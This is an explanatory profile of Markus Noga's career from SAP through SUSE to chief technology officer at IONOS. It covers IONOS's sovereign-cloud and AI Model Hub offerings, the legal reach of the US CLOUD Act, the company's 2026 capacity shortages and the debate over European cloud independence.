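Linux is an operating system, the software that divides a computer's processor and memory among programs. Anyone can copy it for free, but banks and factories pay companies like SUSE for a tested version, years of security fixes and help when a server fails. HANA, the database Noga had launched as a cloud service at SAP, runs on Linux, so he probably already knew some of SUSE's market.

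He told Chowdhry that he moved "to dive even deeper into technology again", and that he remembered Linux fondly from his student days. Techstrong TV's *Linux at 30*, a video interview, gives his title as vice president of solutions technology. Linux dates from 1991, so the interview is probably from 2021. He later became general manager of the Linux business, but his biographies don't give the date.

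Noga published posts on SUSE's blog in October 2020, May 2022 and July 2022. The May post promoted the company's annual conference. The July post announced that SUSE's main server product was a "Leader" in virtualization software, which divides one physical server into several virtual ones. Neither of the 2022 titles mentions AI.

### The job at IONOS

IONOS mainly sells domain names, email and websites to small and medium-sized businesses. It also rents computing power to larger companies and public bodies. IONOS (2026) reported 6.81 million customers and revenue of €348.4 million for the first quarter of 2026.

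According to IONOS's *Management*, Noga leads the technical development of all the company's international hosting and cloud products, including those of the Arsys and Fasthosts brands. He is also responsible for the data centres in Germany, France, Spain, the UK and the US, and for the networks inside and between them. He told Chowdhry in April 2024 that the company ran more than 100,000 servers. He said the hardest part of the job was switching quickly between subjects, for example from platform design to budgets or a data centre move. He also wanted the group's brands to share more technology instead of each maintaining its own.

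One highlight of Noga's first year, by his account, was a security attestation for C5, a demanding standard from Germany's federal cybersecurity office. Such attestations help a provider win government work. In April 2024, IONOS (2024) announced a five-year framework contract to build a private cloud for the ITZBund, which provides IT for 200 federal authorities. The cloud runs in the ITZBund's own data centres, so the government keeps physical control of the machines. Noga's part in winning the contract is unclear.

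A fault in autumn 2026 illustrates the more routine work. IONOS (2026) reported on its status page that a small share of the cloud servers created, restarted or moved since 22 October had started without a working network connection. The servers otherwise ran normally, and switching them off and on again did not help. Engineers traced the fault to the network configuration of the underlying machines. They paused some routine maintenance, because moving servers could trigger the fault again, and declared the problem solved on 16 November. Noga is responsible for networks, but the notices don't name the people who directed the repair.

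### Renting an open AI model

Noga told Chowdhry that IONOS had launched a beta of its AI model hosting "in winter", meaning the winter of 2023–24. IONOS now sells the service as the AI Model Hub. Europe Alternatives, a directory of European providers, lists its launch date as 1 August 2024.

The service relies on open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so others can run their own copies. RWTH Aachen University's IT Center, which is piloting IONOS's cloud, lists two of them among the AI applications it offers: Llama, a text model from the American company Meta, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

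Suppose a German town council wants software to summarise letters from residents. With a service like this, the process works as follows:

1. IONOS copies the weights of an open model onto its own servers in a European data centre.
2. The council's program sends a letter to those servers over an encrypted connection, with a key that identifies the council's account.
3. The model processes the letter there and generates a summary.
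4. IONOS sends the summary back and charges the council for the use.

Even if the council chooses Meta's Llama, Meta never sees the letter, because the copy runs without connecting to the company. The council also doesn't have to buy specialised computers. Noga's teams at SAP had trained models on business data, whereas IONOS supplies the machines and staff to run models that others have trained.

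With a US provider, the council would still send a letter and receive a summary, and the server might even be in Frankfurt, where the big American clouds have data centres. The main difference is who controls the server. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, American authorities can order a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever that data is stored. A letter on an American company's server in Frankfurt is therefore subject to both European and American law. If a purely German company held the letter, US authorities would normally have to ask their German counterparts for help.

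IONOS makes this difference a selling point. Its cloud architect Schmidt (2024) presented the hub to a group of SAP users in Magdeburg in November 2024, in *Sicherer KI-Betrieb aus der souveränen deutschen Cloud* ("Secure AI operation from the sovereign German cloud"). A sovereign cloud keeps data and control under the customer's own jurisdiction, here European law. On a sales page, *The sovereign cloud for businesses and institutions*, IONOS even promises complete independence from US and Chinese jurisdictions.

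That promise is too sweeping. IONOS has data centres and customers in the United States, and American courts can claim authority over foreign companies that do business there. Whether an American order could cover a letter stored in Germany would depend on the case. German authorities can also obtain data with a valid order. The council still has to trust IONOS, because the model can only process readable text.

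Running open models in Europe also protects customers from losing access to them. In June 2026, European Cloud, a news site, reported that US export controls on two Anthropic models had forced a shutdown for users outside the United States. A provider that already has a copy of an open model can keep running it, but it can't offer customers models whose developers keep the weights private. Europe would also still depend on the US for new hardware, because the specialised chips mostly come from American companies.

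### Noga's case for European clouds

Noga gave a talk in Berlin called "Sovereign AI for everyone - Simple, powerful and compliant", according to AIDAQ's undated speaker page *Dr Markus Noga*, which doesn't summarize the talk. The title fits the Model Hub well because customers have no servers to manage and the data stays under European law, but a title alone is weak evidence of what he argued. He was hardly more specific with Chowdhry, saying only that IONOS offered its services on top of a "sovereign digital stack".

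The company's chief executive, Achim Weiß, has said more explicitly that sensitive data in particular is better off with European providers. Nextcloud, a German maker of open-source file-sharing software, quotes him in an announcement about the two companies' partnership. Noga probably agrees, given what he sells.

Noga's most specific public claim is that IONOS has enough spare capacity and that scaling up is not a problem. He made it to The Register, a British technology news site, according to a summary in Briefly's *IONOS says it has 'capacity' as Europe ponders binning US*. The article covered a Nextcloud summit where European providers argued that customers could feasibly move away from the big American clouds.

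Briefly does not date the interview, but it is probably from June 2025. Nextcloud announced a summit in Munich for 5 June, and Nextcloud (2026) described the one on 9 June 2026 as its second. If Noga was speaking at the second summit, he did so three days before IONOS reported a capacity limit in Frankfurt.

Speakers at the summit also raised "sovereignty washing", which means selling a service as sovereign when it isn't. Buyers have no common EU standard to check such claims against. Bômont (2025), an analyst at the EU Institute for Security Studies, wrote that an attempt to agree on one certificate for cloud security had turned into a political dispute over how to treat American providers. Member states still had their own standards, which fragmented the market.

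### Was there enough capacity?

A cloud company's spare capacity is the servers that are installed and running but not rented. IONOS's *New cloud data centre in Frankfurt* describes a site of 8,080 square metres with enough room to expand quickly when demand is high. That room adds spare capacity only once IONOS has servers running in it, and in 2026 the company ran short of some kinds of server.

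The first trouble that year was with the system that sets up new resources for customers. Between 3 and 6 May, it was slow or unavailable at all locations for about 36 hours in total, according to IONOS's *Limited access to provisioning services, DCD, Managed Kubernetes* (2026). This failure doesn't prove that the company had too few machines, but it had much the same effect as a shortage on customers trying to move to IONOS that week.

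The June notices do describe shortages. On 12 June, IONOS reported that limited capacity in Frankfurt East prevented customers from creating two of its three MongoDB database editions there. They could use the most expensive edition or another location. The notice was still open in mid-November, although the status page listed ordinary computing and storage at the site as working normally.

Six days after the first notice, IONOS warned of a shortage of GPU servers, which contain the chips that most AI models run on. According to Pingoru's *IONOS Cloud incident* (2026), a copy of the warning, IONOS advised customers not to shut down a running GPU server, because another customer might take it and they would probably be unable to restart. The company could not say exactly when it would add more servers.

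So Noga's claim may have been right for ordinary servers in 2025, but by June 2026 it did not hold for the machines most relevant to sovereign AI. The notices include no numbers, so it is hard to tell how severe the shortage was. They also concern customers who rent a whole GPU server. The Model Hub is a separate service, and the status page listed it as working in November.

American providers have had similar problems. DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims* reported that Amazon's chief executive said in late 2026 that the company's cloud capacity for 2027 was largely sold out. The statement did not cover EC2, Amazon's standard service for renting servers. A customer looking for AI chips might therefore have trouble in either Europe or the United States.

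The amount of spare capacity needed also depends on how many customers move. If a provider with 100,000 servers keeps 10% of them free, a company that needs 200 servers fits in easily, but 50 such companies would fill all the free space. Noga could therefore truthfully promise room to any one company without being able to take every company that wants to move.

Francesco Bonfiglio doubts that European cloud providers can compete separately. He used to head Gaia-X, an association set up to build a shared European cloud infrastructure. In AI Now Institute's *Why Europe's Cloud Ambitions Have Failed*, he says the providers' weaknesses are fragmentation and limited capacity. He had made a similar case at IONOS's summit in 2024, and IONOS's *A European Cloud Alternative* (2024) reports his view that they must join forces to compete with the American giants. Bonfiglio has a commercial interest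 in this, since he founded a company to connect them. Still, the shortages at IONOS support his point about capacity.

The range of services is less of a problem for customers with ordinary needs. *Sovereign Cloud made in Europe*, a review of IONOS's cloud by the IT consultancy ConSol, found a broad portfolio that covers what a company needs to build and run a modern cloud environment. Moving is harder for a company that has built its programs around a database or AI service that only Amazon or Microsoft sells, because it has to rewrite those programs first.

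In June 2025, IONOS and the construction company Hochtief told the European Commission that they were interested in building an "AI gigafactory" with over 50,000 GPUs that would start operating in 2027 at the earliest (IONOS, 2025). But IONOS's *Bewertung*, a position paper on the EU's plans, calls the costs and risks of such a project very considerable and warns that running it would eventually cost far more than building it. The EU did not open a call for gigafactories, of which it planned up to seven, until July 2026, according to European Cloud, so the project could not have eased that summer's shortage.

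### Noga's position in late 2026

Noga was still chief technology officer of IONOS on 7 November 2026, when the company's management page listed him with his full range of duties. No later announcement of his departure is known.

Noga's role probably narrowed somewhat in September 2025, when Andreas Nauerz joined IONOS as chief product officer and took responsibility for global product strategy, the portfolio and innovation. Noga kept technical development, data centres and networks. He had told Chowdhry in 2024 that he set priorities and strategy together with product management, so the split was not entirely new. IONOS has a second product chief, Patrick Schaudel, who handles products for small and medium-sized businesses, including their AI features.

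Nauerz now also speaks for IONOS on sovereign AI. In an interview published by Noxtua, a legal AI company that uses IONOS's servers, he argued that courts and governments need infrastructure that is legally and technically beyond reproach.

Noga belongs to the management team but not to the group's executive board, which in June 2026 consisted of Weiß, the finance chief and the commercial chief, according to IONOS. Weiß will step down on 31 March 2027. Thomas Saueressig will succeed him, trend reported in *Ionos holt neuen Chef vom Softwarekonzern SAP* (2026). Saueressig joined SAP's executive board in 2019, while Noga was still running machine learning there, but it is unclear how closely the two worked together.
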